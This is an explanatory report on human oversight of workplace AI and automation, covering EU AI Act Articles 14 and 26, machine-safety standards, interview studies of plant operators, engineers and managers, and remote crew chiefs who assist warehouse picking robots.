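For the foundry's job-allocating software, this could mean a screen that shows which data produced each assignment, a warning when the data are incomplete, and a control that lets the shift manager move a worker back. The manager would not have to approve assignments before they took effect. Article 14 never uses the phrase "human in the loop". Like the 2019 expert guidelines, it concerns the ability to intervene, so a person who monitors the system and can step in could satisfy it as well as one who approves each decision.

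Article 14 requires human approval only for certain remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anybody acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. No similar rule covers the allocation of work.

### What the employer must do

An override button doesn't help if nobody on shift is allowed to press it. Article 26 addresses this by placing duties on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to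 health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

An employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system at the workplace. The overseer may overrule the software, but Article 26 doesn't give workers the right to refuse tasks the software has changed. In the terms Pereira and colleagues used, the worker gets information without the standing to contest the decision. National rules on consulting workers may add further requirements.

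The company remains free to organise its own resources, so it can choose an operator, a manager or an engineer as overseer. The article does not require that person to be on the factory floor.

### What applies in December 2026

Neither article binds anyone yet. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

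| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first prohibitions, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 20 January 2027 | The EU Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for listed uses, including managing workers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, with machinery covered through its own regulation |

The literacy duty already applies, even to low-risk systems, so the foundry must take measures to help the inspector understand the crack-finding model. But the amended wording does not require the foundry to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

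Some systems will be exempt from the later duties for years. If a supplier sells the first copy of a scheduler in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model after the deadline, and neither the supplier nor its private customers will have to meet the high-risk duties until the design changes significantly. Lawmakers wanted to avoid disrupting products already on the market, but the rule also gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes.

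The Machinery Directive of 2006 governs new machines until January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces it. *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, an article by the testing company Intertek, stresses that the Omnibus did not change that date. The Omnibus did move machinery to a different part of the AI Act's annex, so Articles 14 and 26 will not apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. Instead, the European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

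Those requirements must reflect the AI Act's design rules, including Article 14 on human oversight. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, which sets out the duties of organizations that use high-risk AI. A camera that stops a robot will therefore have to allow effective oversight, but the AI Act won't require the factory to assign a competent person to provide it. General health and safety law will still require the employer to assess risks and train workers.

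DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by a technology industry association, welcomed the change because it spares manufacturers from proving the same machine safe under two laws. The association estimated that a typical small or medium-sized firm would save up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the move "so concerning", arguing that AI is taking over functions that mechanical safeguards or human judgement used to perform. The two positions could both hold in principle, because the new requirements must give protection consistent with the AI Act. Whether they do will depend on how the Commission writes the requirements, and the absence of the employer's duty supports the critics' concern.

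The Machinery Regulation also treats an emergency stop as a back-up to other safeguards, never a substitute for them. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. Autonomous mobile machinery must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information remotely and start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate when that function is inactive. This requirement comes closer than anything in Article 14 to making a person on the loop a condition of operation, although it doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise.

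### How machine-safety standards treat the person

Suppose a robot at the foundry lifts hot housings out of the casting machine. Its builder would probably turn to ISO 10218:2025, the international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the cell around it. These standards are voluntary, but manufacturers commonly use them to show that they comply with the law.

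The standard follows the usual order of machine safety. Designers first remove hazards where they can, then guard against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. The builder might fence the cell and fit a gate that stops the robot when opened. Where people have to share the space, scanners can slow the robot as a person approaches, or the robot can limit the force of any contact. These safeguards work without anyone having to approve a movement or notice danger.

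One common task, teaching the robot a new path, does put a person in the control loop. An engineer may have to stand inside the fence holding a three-position switch, and the robot moves only while the engineer holds the switch in the middle position. The robot is designed to stop if the engineer lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either. It also may not normally exceed 250 millimetres per second, which gives the engineer a chance to step away.

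ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, offers a method that accepts a less reliable control when a person may be able to avoid the hazard. Engineers assess how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the hazard. For a serious hazard with frequent exposure, the control must reach level e, the highest, if avoidance is scarcely possible, and level d if it is possible under certain conditions. Level e allows between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and level d allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, a rate about ten times higher.

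Process plants arrive at a similar figure for an operator who responds to an alarm. Take a tank whose level controller fails once in ten years, and a company that will tolerate an overflow once in 10,000 years. An alarm calls the operator, who can close a valve by hand, and an automatic shut-off stands behind the operator. In layer of protection analysis, a common method for such cases, analysts conventionally assume that the operator fails at least one time in ten. If *p* is the chance that the shut-off fails when needed, then

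0.1 × 0.1 × p ≤ 0.0001, so p ≤ 0.01

Without the operator, *p* could be no higher than 0.001. Because the operator reduces the risk by a factor of ten, the shut-off has to reduce it by a further factor of 100.

Even that credit requires a clear alarm that does not depend on the part that failed, a practised response by the operator and enough time, often ten minutes or more. The foundry's exception handler would therefore earn no credit for a crack that the model passed with high confidence, because the model's error would also prevent the alarm.

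The United States takes a similar approach to machine hazards. The federal rule on machine guarding, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires employers to protect operators and others nearby with one or more guarding methods, such as barriers, two-hand controls or electronic safety devices. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on general rules like this one and on the employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. None of these rules is equivalent to Article 26 for software that allocates work.

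### Two systems in one foundry

The casting inspection system scores each housing and operates a gate. If the gate could crush a hand, the foundry has to guard it. As long as the guard doesn't depend on the model, a wrong score can't injure anyone at the gate. The system is then used only for quality control, so the AI Act doesn't require anyone to oversee it.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to a model that checks only quality, but research papers can give a different impression. In *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026) tested ways of showing what drives a model's outputs, partly on a public set of 7,348 photographs of pump-impeller castings. They present human-in-the-loop oversight as central to trust in such systems, which may be good engineering advice, but they also cite the Act's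 requirements for high-risk systems in industry.

The boundary is less clear when a cracked casting could damage other property, such as the customer's motor. The Act's amended definition of a safety component includes danger to property, but the new exception for quality control mentions only health and safety. The draft guidelines seem to link the danger to the product that contains the AI. Here that product is the sorting machine, not the pump, so the inspector probably stays outside the high-risk class. A foundry that casts brake parts would have more reason to seek legal advice.

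The software that moved the inspector to packing because of slower response times allocates tasks based on individual behaviour, which makes it high-risk under the draft guidelines' interpretation. From December 2027, its supplier must design it so that people can oversee it, and the foundry must appoint someone to do so and inform the workers. The General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. When it permits such a decision, the person usually has the right to ask for human intervention.

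| Question | Casting inspector, quality only | Allocator that scores behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it high-risk? | No | Yes |
| Must the design allow oversight? | No | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Must the employer appoint a competent overseer? | No | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Must somebody approve each decision? | No | No |
| Does the AI literacy duty apply? | Yes, now | Yes, now |

The inspection system could also become high-risk if it is used to evaluate the inspector's performance. Suppose the foundry adds the fake cracks that Rožanec and colleagues suggested, and AI software turns the inspector's answers into an attention score for the manager. The foundry would then have to assign someone to oversee the scoring software, but still not the software that checks the castings.

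### What the law leaves undefined

The AI Act does not specify how much time an overseer needs, how many decisions one person can handle, or what share of errors a person must catch for oversight to count as effective. A foundry might name its production manager as overseer of 400 job assignments a shift, with two spare minutes an hour for the task. The manager clearly has authority, but whether that much time amounts to "necessary support" is debatable.

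The term "authority" is also vague. An operator might be allowed to reverse an assignment but know that every reversal will count against the shift's output target. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, is more specific, but it applies to digital labour platforms, such as delivery apps, and so does not cover most foundries. It requires platforms to give overseers the authority to override automated decisions and protects overseers from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Article 26 has no equivalent protection.

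Some of the Act's phrases fit machines better than management software. A robot can halt in a "safe state" by holding still, but if scheduling software halts just before a shift, workers may not know where to work. A supplier could define the safe state as reverting to the previous day's rota or having a manager assign work by phone, but the Act doesn't specify which would be sufficient.

It is also unclear when the rules on monitoring workers cover fatigue monitoring. The draft guidelines exclude systems used purely for medical or safety reasons, but include physiological measurements, such as fatigue, when employers use them to evaluate performance. Software that moves a tired inspector away from hot metal might serve both purposes. Classification starts with the purpose the supplier declares, but a manager could later use the same fatigue score to help decide whom to promote.

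The amended Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reported in May 2026 that guidance on the duties themselves was in preparation. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, already has a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. Until official standards are ready, suppliers and employers have to decide for themselves what "effectively" means and be prepared to defend their answer to a regulator.

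## How do operators, engineers and managers understand the role?

The AI Act lets each company decide who oversees a system and how much authority that person needs. People in a plant have usually settled these questions already, by habit and rank, including who may change a setting and who decides when someone disagrees with the system's output. But an operator, an engineer and a manager at the same plant may answer them differently.

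Researchers who interview operators, engineers and managers tend to ask about work, tools and robots, not about the phrase "human in the loop". The best guide to how each group understands the role is therefore what its members think an operator should know, decide and be accountable for.

### Two plants and two tools

In *Process industry disrupted* (2025), Vegter, Blok and Wesselink examined this question in the process industry, where operators run plants that make substances such as chemicals and medicines. They used "ethics parallel research", which means studying a technology's moral consequences during its development, so that the findings can change the design. A humanities scholar joined a group at Radboud University in the Netherlands that built data tools for industry, and took part in its meetings with companies.

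The researchers struggled to get access to plants. They built up contacts with six companies, but managers at four eventually said no because the plans looked too academic for the business or too exploratory to bring a direct benefit. Most of the companies had no AI yet, and those with new tools weren't ready to let outsiders examine them.

Of the two that agreed, a chemical plant was considering a tool still in development, and a pharmaceutical plant, where many processes involve living cells, had recently started using one. Both tools analysed production data to support people's decisions. The fieldwork ran from autumn 2019 to early 2021, and when the pandemic closed the sites to visitors, operators walked round with a tablet and explained their work over video. The researchers list eighteen people by job title, nine from each plant, and only four of the titles include the word "operator".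 The plants also made different products and the tools were different, so a contrast between the plants may not be due to the tool's arrival.

### A meeting without operators

In spring 2020, the academic developing the chemical plant's tool presented it to staff online. His model divided the plant into blocks, such as a mixer or a heater, and used past production data to look for hidden relations between them. He wanted people from different jobs to attend because each would know something different about what the data meant. A plant manager, a production manager and a senior technologist came, but no operators did. Staff said it was harder to include operators because they had little access to video calls. That may have been true, but an operator gave the researchers a video tour of the site a few months later. Vegter and colleagues suspect a culture of leaving operators out.

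The managers were sceptical. One said that earlier big-data projects at the plant had produced physically impossible results, and that correlations might work for consumer behaviour but not for chemical processes. Any valid findings were usually marginal, such as changing a temperature by a few degrees, and anyone familiar with the process could have suggested them. The technologist thought the model could help explain afterwards why a batch had gone badly. They all agreed that the model was too rough to give operators concrete suggestions, and that the technologist should keep it for troubleshooting and refinement.

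The plant manager then explained why operators shouldn't have it yet. If staff decide from experience to raise a temperature and accept some loss of efficiency, they don't want a notification about it every half hour. The manager called the workforce "extremely conservative" and meant it as praise, since repetitive work with a lot of responsibility calls for caution and a healthy dislike of technology that isn't transparent. Any innovation also means rewriting the scripts operators use to train for different scenarios. Each script gives every person a part, so everyone knows what to do and who is responsible, even if something minor breaks down on a Sunday afternoon.

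Engineers were more eager than operators to experiment, so the manager wanted them to interpret the tool's output and turn it into suggestions for the control room the next morning. The human in the loop would therefore be an engineer. Operators could question the engineer about a suggestion, but they couldn't see the model's results. Because the manager respected the operators' caution, they would not have to use a half-finished tool, but they would also have no part in the discussions about finishing it.

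### Doing nothing while the plant runs

The engineers had a lower opinion of operators' knowledge. One said that of about 30 operators in the shift, four or five really understood the process, and the rest reasoned from past experience with the equipment. This engineer valued the operators' tinkering because it could show engineers what to automate next, and needed good relations with them to try things out. But the engineer also thought that nobody should ever take an operator's word for something.

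One engineer thought that operators should sit at the control panel and leave the settings alone while the plant ran itself. They could act if something stopped or looked abnormal, but otherwise "in principle the operator shouldn't do anything". This is close to the job that Bainbridge warned would leave operators out of practice. Vegter and colleagues link the remark to the engineer's own responsibility for the process. It is harder to find out why a batch changed if other people have been adjusting it by hand.

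In another story, the operator at the panel usually wrote out a list of about twenty checks, and an engineer suggested automating it so that anyone could print the whole list at once. The operators were so attached to their list that the engineers dropped the idea, and the engineer laughed about it afterwards. He or she doesn't seem to have found out whether writing the list by hand wasted time or helped operators get a feel for the state of the plant.

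The video tours showed more of what operators know. At the chemical plant, an operator followed the steps of production past silos, heaters and coolers, checking temperatures, pressures and possible leaks. The operator also took samples to the laboratory and analysed them. When a membrane in one of the large installations might be leaking, two operators spent an eight-hour shift washing and soaking it. At the pharmaceutical plant, an operator read the oxygen level and acidity of a bioreactor, a large tank for processes with living cells, and reasoned aloud about whether it was contaminated and whether to depart from the routine steps.

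Operators follow scripts, but they need experience to recognise when a script no longer fits. The engineer was right that operators reason from experience, but they disagree about how much that reasoning is worth. The disagreement matters in practice because the chemical plant was already cutting back on the rounds. The manager said nobody was losing a job but the plant needed fewer new staff than before, so fewer people would walk the site on each shift. Some operators feared being responsible for the whole plant with only three workers.

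### The tool that one operator still opened

Operators at the pharmaceutical plant already had a monitoring system for the bioreactors when the new tool arrived with its own interface. A senior operator told the researchers that using the tool properly would take a second screen, which nobody could watch for eight hours on end. The tool also sent alarms by email. The operator at first logged in every day to deal with them, then less and less often. Nobody else still logged in, and the operator said, "My colleagues have stopped trying."

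The tool had been useful, though. Once, when the operator was working in another building, it emailed a warning that the pH in a tank was falling. The ordinary monitoring system showed nothing noticeable, and its pH alarm sounded only below a fixed limit. The operator went to check and solved the problem quickly. The operator also liked being able to compare batches, and wanted the tool on a big screen to give everyone an overview. The plant had the means to do this but hadn't.

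On this account, operators gave up on the tool because it took attention they couldn't spare, and because they couldn't tell what each alarm in a related warning system was for. Vegter and colleagues add their own explanation, which is that operators felt they were losing their perception of the process. This left them less able to argue from what they knew and gave them a reason to reject the tool altogether. Their explanation fits the tours better than it fits the interview, in which the operator mostly complains about screens and emails.

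Operators at this plant overruled the software by no longer logging in, without having to press an override button. That left engineers nothing to correct, whereas an inspector who rejects a model's verdict at least leaves a record they can learn from. A manager who looked only at the list of installed software would think the operators were still using it.

The plant's lead for data analytics blamed the models more readily than the operators. Some operators found a model redundant, others said it raised alarms at the wrong time, and others thought it inferior to human expertise. A model could work well in theory and still give its user only the message "this process needs your attention but I can't tell you why". The lead wanted feedback loops that would let users disagree with the model. Pereira and colleagues distinguish explaining a decision from letting a worker refuse it, and the lead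 wanted both. A process specialist at the plant said the team had recently changed its approach. It used to present operators with a model and ask for their response, but now it asks which production problems are hard to identify and whether a model could help.

### Decisional, relational and perceptual change

Vegter and colleagues group their findings under three headings from Danaher and Sætra's taxonomy of how technology changes moral beliefs.

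*Decisional* change happens while a tool is still in development, because the people developing it are also deciding who will have which duties. At the chemical plant meeting, the technologist became responsible for the model. The plant manager also expected operators to cope with a crashed computer program as they had once coped with a leaky pipe. Colleagues blame each other for failing in their duties, so new duties change who can be blamed. When nobody can see how a model works, it is also less clear what anyone should have noticed.

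*Relational* change affects the balance of power between engineers and operators. Engineers already had more say over how the plant worked, and new tools let them change more of the operators' job or move parts of it "behind the wallpaper", as people at the chemical plant put it.

*Perceptual* change affects how operators see the process. An operator who thinks of the work as handling data may judge a situation differently from one who thinks in terms of heat and pressure, and may come to see different actions as acceptable.

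The researchers recommend that operators take part in developing the AI, give feedback while the company introduces it, and be able to adapt it so that they can shape their own view of the process. They write that Industry 4.0 treated the problem as "suboptimal use" of good tools, and that Industry 5.0 should treat it as "suboptimal development".

The headings overlap, since a duty towards a colleague is also a relation with one, and the evidence under them is uneven. The chemical plant provides good evidence of decisional change, because the researchers watched people assign the duties. The evidence for relational change is weaker, because engineers said what they would like operators to do, which doesn't show that the tool shifted power. The perceptual claim is weaker still, because most operators had stopped opening the tool, so it can't have changed their view of the process very much.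 Vegter and colleagues present all three as risks, and say that their findings are limited in size and in how far they generalise.

### Whose way of running the line

Managers at two European detergent factories worried that their operators knew a great deal but weren't passing it on, the opposite of the worry engineers had at the chemical plant. Kernan Freire, He and colleagues (2024), in *Factory Operators’ Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing*, tested AI assistants there that could record one operator's solution to a fault and offer it to another. The production lines switched between more than a hundred kinds of detergent, usually with two operators to a line, and often had problems.

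The researchers tried four versions of an assistant over two years. In the first, a researcher played a voice assistant over a headset. The second was a text chatbot connected to a simulated production line. The third ran on a phone with live data from the machines, and could also recommend a faster or slower line speed and explain why. The last used GPT-3.5, a large language model from OpenAI, to answer questions from factory documents and operators' reports. The researchers collected 251 comments from 40 participants in interviews, surveys and group sessions, then sorted them by theme. Most of the later tests lasted half an hour or less, so the comments about the assistants are mainly first impressions, while those about the participants' factories draw on much longer experience.

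Managers had asked for the assistants because some shifts performed much better than others and operators often departed from standard procedures. The managers wanted everyone to follow a single best practice. One operator objected that people on the line always adjust to the product and the conditions, and that everyone has their own approach. Another wanted to know how colleagues reached higher speeds. Operators were more willing to learn from each other about faults that had stopped production than about tuning a machine that was already running.

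Managers and operators also disagreed about why hardly anyone used the existing fault-reporting system properly. Managers blamed laziness, having seen operators stand idle. Operators said that running the line left them no time for reports, that the system was unreliable, and that management kept introducing tools without committing to them. Both views had some support. One operator admitted that people often turned over their maintenance cards without doing the task, while another pointed out that the standard work instructions dated from 2003 or 2004.

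In the last version of the assistant, an operator wrote a report on a fault, its cause and the solution. The language model checked whether the reasoning was coherent and consistent with the knowledge base. Someone with the right permissions then approved the report, and after that the assistant could use it to answer a colleague's question without anyone having to approve the answer. Managers insisted that reports be approved and wanted expert operators to do it.

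One manager warned that inadequate answers from the assistant could put safety at risk. Kernan Freire and colleagues suggest reminding operators that they are still responsible for their decisions when they take its advice, which should help them stay critical. But they also expect novices, who stand to gain most from the assistant, to be worse than experts at spotting its mistakes, which would leave novices responsible for errors they lack the experience to catch.

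The sharpest conflict was about cameras. The assistant worked better when it had data on where operators were standing, so the researchers installed cameras that represented each person as an anonymous figure of 18 points. The works council, which represents employees, approved the system, as did all the operators the researchers spoke to. One operator wanted management to cover the entire line with cameras "instead of half-measures". But a manager reported that another had refused to take part because of the tracking, and somebody put a sticker over a camera. Factory managers pressed for a repair, but the researchers took the sticker as a refusal and switched the tracking off. Somebody on the shop floor had changed what the system did, but only through sabotage that the researchers chose to respect.

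Operators may welcome a camera when it monitors the process and saves them an unpleasant job. For *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Ethical AI-Enabled Human-Robot Interaction in Manufacturing*, Bathaei Javareshk, Eimontaite and colleagues (2025) held a workshop with six operators who lift sacks of powder for brewing beer, then interviewed five operators and a safety manager. The workshop group asked for sensors or cameras so they could follow the work without being there. They complained of heavy lifting and airborne dust, so they have less reason than the operators who do rounds at the chemical plant to defend being close to the process.

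### Who decides when to help

Managers and operators can also disagree about whether there will be operators at all. In *Augmented Workforce* (2021), Moencks, Roth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge compared views across ranks without testing any particular product. They interviewed nine people at what they call the strategic level, including a plant director and a chief executive, as well as six instructors who train industrial workers and nine operators. They also observed three training courses. They asked about "operator assistance systems", which range from digital instructions to exoskeletons (frames worn for support or extra strength).

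The strategic group saw people as central to the future factory. They expected more complex products in smaller batches, and thought people would increasingly handle exceptions and errors and improve processes. The instructors were divided. The operators expected robots to do most of the work, with people left to maintain equipment and solve problems. *Worker assistance systems* (Möncks, Roth and Bohné, 2020), an earlier summary for manufacturers, reports that operators feared automation would make them unnecessary.

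The executives' "exception handling" and the operators' "problem-solving" are nearly the same job, but the executives were talking about how important it would be, while the operators were worried about how many people would have it. The operators' fear of redundancy may have been justified. Participants in Moencks and colleagues' study expected far fewer operators in making components and hardly any in inbound logistics, and the manager of the chemical plant was already hiring fewer people. Moencks and colleagues nevertheless treat the fear as a misunderstanding that better communication could prevent.

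Outside training, the operators strongly preferred to start any assistance themselves. One would rather "push the button to be supported". Another expected to feel stupid if the system started helping automatically, because sometimes the task only takes a moment's thought. The operators also doubted that a machine could judge when help was appropriate. Members of the strategic group valued assistance partly because it could guide operators through standard procedures. One thought it could also verify that operators were complying, but a system that runs only when operators want it would be of little use for that purpose.

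All nine operators were apprentices, and their interviews lasted between 13 and 31 minutes. The summary for manufacturers nonetheless reports that experienced operators seem to reject help with tasks they have mastered. The later paper reports more cautiously that some participants had reservations about support with tasks they had been explicitly trained to do. Apprentices can describe what kind of help would annoy them now, but their answers don't show how someone who has run the same line for fifteen years would feel.

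### Who keeps the robot running

In *Middle managers' agency in shaping socially disruptive technologies* (2026), Curzi, Callari and Lohse interviewed 26 middle managers at European manufacturers about collaborative robots, which are designed to share a workspace with people. The interviews took place between April and November 2024 and lasted one to two hours each. About two-thirds of the managers worked where the robots were still in development or on trial. Eight had "engineer" in their job title, so the sample doesn't clearly separate managers from engineers.

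These managers felt pressure from senior leaders, who wanted higher productivity and lower labour costs quickly, and from workers and unions, who wanted to know what would happen to jobs. Several managers therefore chose their words carefully. One said they had to watch how they marketed the technology: "we're not replacing humans, we're enhancing their job". Another said welders worry when they see a robot learning from their decades of expertise, and wonder what that means for them. Curzi and colleagues point out that talk of enhancement can help people to accept a robot while hiding how uncertain its effects on employment are.

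In practice, "human-robot collaboration" often involved less collaboration than the name implies. Managers put some robots behind fences for safety, while others worked separately from people or took turns with them. At one transport company, years of development costing tens of millions had led to a single installation on a production line. Workers could also stop a project without formal authority. At a construction manufacturer, a volunteer tried on an exoskeleton but took it off after some passing operators laughed. The manager never got exoskeletons back onto the shop floor, because the union would always defend an operator who didn't want one.

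The managers expected operators to take on more as robots became more common. One thought the company would be far more agile if operators could fix problems without constantly relying on engineers. The engineer at the chemical plant, who wanted operators to leave the controls alone, might have let them fix a robot that had stopped. Preparing operators to fix problems means teaching them how the system works and letting them practise.

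Extra training also gives operators more responsibility. One manager said that a trained operator becomes responsible for keeping the system running, and that people start to wonder whether the robot supports them or they support the robot. Another said workers ask whether their pay will go down because a robot shares the job. Earlier research tended to see such training as benefiting both sides, since the company keeps production going and the workers keep their jobs. Curzi and colleagues found the effects more mixed, and recommend that companies assess the risks to workers' health and reconsider how they recognise and pay for the added duties.

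The researchers interviewed no operators and heard about these worries only second-hand, from managers. But the worries are inconvenient for those managers, which makes them more credible than the managers' assurances that robots enhance people's jobs.

### Where they agree

Almost everyone in these studies expects operators to handle the exceptions. The engineer who wanted operators to do nothing allowed for stoppages and abnormalities, executives and apprentices both expected people to solve the problems that machines can't, and middle managers wanted operators who could get a robot going again. The arguments about authority mostly concern periods when the plant is running normally. If Bainbridge is right that the skill for emergencies comes from everyday control, the outcome of those arguments also affects how well operators can handle the exceptions.

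People can also agree that operators should handle exceptions without agreeing on what an exception is. At the pharmaceutical plant, the monitoring system classed a falling pH as normal because it hadn't yet reached the alarm limit, but the senior operator expected a problem. Under the system's definition, whoever sets that limit also decides when the operator's job begins.

People at different ranks also dislike unexplained warnings. The senior operator, the data-analytics lead and the manager of the chemical plant all complained about alarms or tools that don't make their reasons clear. At the detergent factories, a manager and an operator each said the assistant should support operators, not take over from them. Both also thought their factory wasted time on faults somebody had already solved. The manager estimated the loss at a few hours a week, and the operator at about half an hour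 a day per line.

The groups find it harder to agree on operators' knowledge and responsibility because they want different things. Engineers and managers value operators' knowledge when they can automate it or pass it on to others, whereas some operators see it as personal skill that doesn't transfer. Managers want operators to take responsibility for more of the system, but none of the studies reports a company that had given operators an equal say in choosing or designing it.

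### Who speaks for the operators

| Study | People who took part | Operators among them | Technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vegter and colleagues | 18 listed by job title | 4 | Two data-analytic tools, one not yet in use |
| Kernan Freire and colleagues | 40 | 15, plus others in mixed groups | Four assistants, the last using GPT-3.5 |
| Moencks and colleagues | 24 interviewed | 9, all apprentices | No particular system |
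| Curzi and colleagues | 26 | None | Collaborative robots, mostly in development or on trial |
| Bathaei Javareshk and colleagues | 6 in a workshop, 6 in interviews | 6 and 5 | A planned robot cell with safety monitoring |

Samples this small can show that some people hold a view and what reasons they give, but not how common the view is. One engineer's opinion of 30 operators does not represent engineers in general, and the senior operator's account of the abandoned tool comes from a single interview.

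The technology is also old or was not yet in place. GPT-3.5 is several generations behind the models that companies can buy in late 2026. A current model would probably handle factory jargon better and might be able to explain why a batch needs attention, which would remove some of the operators' complaints. Operators would still need to know whether they may act on their own judgement when they disagree with the model. Some of the same questions come up in warehouse interviews about systems that people use every day.

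Managers had a large say in whom the researchers could hear. Managers at four of six companies turned Vegter and colleagues away, and the two companies that agreed did not allow full publication of the transcripts. The managers of the detergent factories set the project's original aims. Kernan Freire and colleagues talked to operators without a manager present whenever they could, and tried to make clear that they did not work for management. Even so, they concluded from the sticker on the camera that operators may not feel safe openly opposing a new tool.

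## What does the person in the loop do in an automated warehouse?

Warehouses combine people and software in two nearly opposite ways. In one, a robot picks up the goods, and when its software can't handle an item, a remote worker looks at a picture and chooses what the robot does next. In the other, software decides which goods to move, in what order and often how fast, and a person walks, lifts and scans. Robot suppliers use "human in the loop" for the remote worker, but researchers sometimes also use it for the person moving the goods. *New team mates in the warehouse* (2022), a research agenda on people who work alongside warehouse machines, notes that system designers often neglect "the actual blue-collar workers in the loop", meaning the people who store, pick and pack.

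### Sending a picture to a crew chief

Plus One Robotics, a company in San Antonio, Texas, supplies robots and software that unload pallets and place parcels on sorting lines. It also provides remote helpers around the clock, whom it calls crew chiefs. Robotics 24/7's *How Supervised Autonomy Keeps Robot Arms Moving* and a crew chief's own account, Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, describe most of the cycle:

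1. A camera photographs the items in front of the robot. The software looks for one to pick and computes how confident it is in the result.
2. If the confidence is above a threshold, the robot picks the item without anyone's approval.
3. If it is below the threshold, the robot pauses and the software sends a request to a crew chief. In Logistics Matters' *Supervised autonomy*, the company's chief executive, Erik Nieves, compares this to phoning a friend.
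4. The crew chief sees what the robot's camera sees and indicates which parcel to pick. If the container is empty, the crew chief clicks "Empty" and the robot moves on to the next one.
5. The robot carries out the instruction and goes back to working alone.
6. The software can store the answer, and engineers can later use it to train the model.

Plus One Robotics' *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* distinguishes the company's version of human-in-the-loop from others by practical details, including what data reaches the person, what the person can send back, how quickly they must answer, what the robot does in the meantime, and how many robots share one person. These details matter because the article also suggests that anyone who pulls tangled hair out of a robot vacuum cleaner may be a human in the loop.

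### How many robots one person can serve

The company took a sample of 60 robots at five customers. Crew chiefs had intervened in 3.8 million of the robots' 250 million picks:

3.8 million / 250 million = 0.0152

That is about 1.5%, or one pick in 66. According to the company, crew chiefs respond in 2 to 5 seconds and the robot stops for 5 to 10 seconds.

The workload also depends on how fast the robots pick, which the company doesn't give. Assume 1,000 picks an hour. (The robots in the sample averaged about 4.2 million picks each. At that speed this would take two eight-hour shifts a day, five days a week, for a year, so the assumption is reasonable if the sample covers about a year.) Each robot then produces

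1,000 × 0.0152 = 15.2 requests an hour

If a request occupies the crew chief for as long as the robot stands still, one robot takes up between 76 and 152 seconds of the crew chief's hour. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so one fully occupied person could serve

3,600 / 152 ≈ 24 robots, up to 3,600 / 76 ≈ 47 robots

The company's other material fits this range. The crew chief who describes the job can control 20 or more robots at once. Robotics 24/7 reports that an intervention usually takes about six seconds, which would allow one person to handle 39 robots.

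No sensible company would keep a crew chief fully occupied, though, because requests arrive irregularly and robots would have to queue. Suppose each request takes *s* seconds and the crew chief is busy for a share *ρ* of the time. If requests arrive at random, a standard formula for the average wait before the crew chief gets to one is

w = ρ · s / (2 · (1 − ρ))

With 20 robots and six seconds per request, the crew chief is busy about half the time and a robot waits about 3 seconds. With 30 robots, the crew chief is busy three-quarters of the time and the wait rises to 9 or 10 seconds. Real waits could be longer because requests may come in bursts. Plus One Robotics says that packages get bigger and change colour before the winter holidays, which could make many robots need help in the same week.

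Nieves told Robotics 24/7 that interventions won't get much shorter, so to give each crew chief more robots, the company has to reduce how often robots need help. It can do this by improving its models or by lowering the confidence threshold, though a lower threshold leaves more guesses unchecked.

Plus One Robotics (2026) announced in April that its robots had passed two billion picks, twice as many as two years earlier. The company still describes its system as human-in-the-loop but gives no new intervention rate, so it is unclear whether the rate has risen or fallen. At the old rate, the second billion picks would have needed about 15 million interventions.

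A comparison with shops is also of limited help. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* reprints a report by the news site Rest of World on people in Manila who monitor robots in the back rooms of more than 300 Tokyo shops. When a robot dropped a can, a worker would put on a virtual-reality headset and use joysticks to help recover it, which demands much more than clicking on a parcel. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, drawing on the same report, says that each operator supervises up to 50 robots and that the robots work alone 96% of the time. But if 50 robots each need help 4% of the time, an average of two need it at any given moment, so either operators share the work or the robots spend some of that 4% waiting.

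Plus One Robotics' savings figures are harder to reconcile. The company says 300,000 interventions would cost $15 million if local staff handled them ($50 each) and $750,000 if handled remotely ($2.50 each). At those rates, 3.8 million remote interventions would have saved about $180 million, but the company says they saved its customers nearly $5 million in 2023. Many of the requests may not have needed a visit, or may date from other years, but the company doesn't explain the gap. The intervention rate is more credible because it is a simple count, although the company chose the sample while promoting its own service.

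### What a few seconds leave room for

Six seconds is enough time for a person to see where one parcel ends and the next begins, or to notice that a container is empty, but not to find out why a parcel is damaged, ask a colleague, or reconsider whether a robot should be handling this kind of goods. The software has already set the question, so the job depends mainly on quick, accurate perception.

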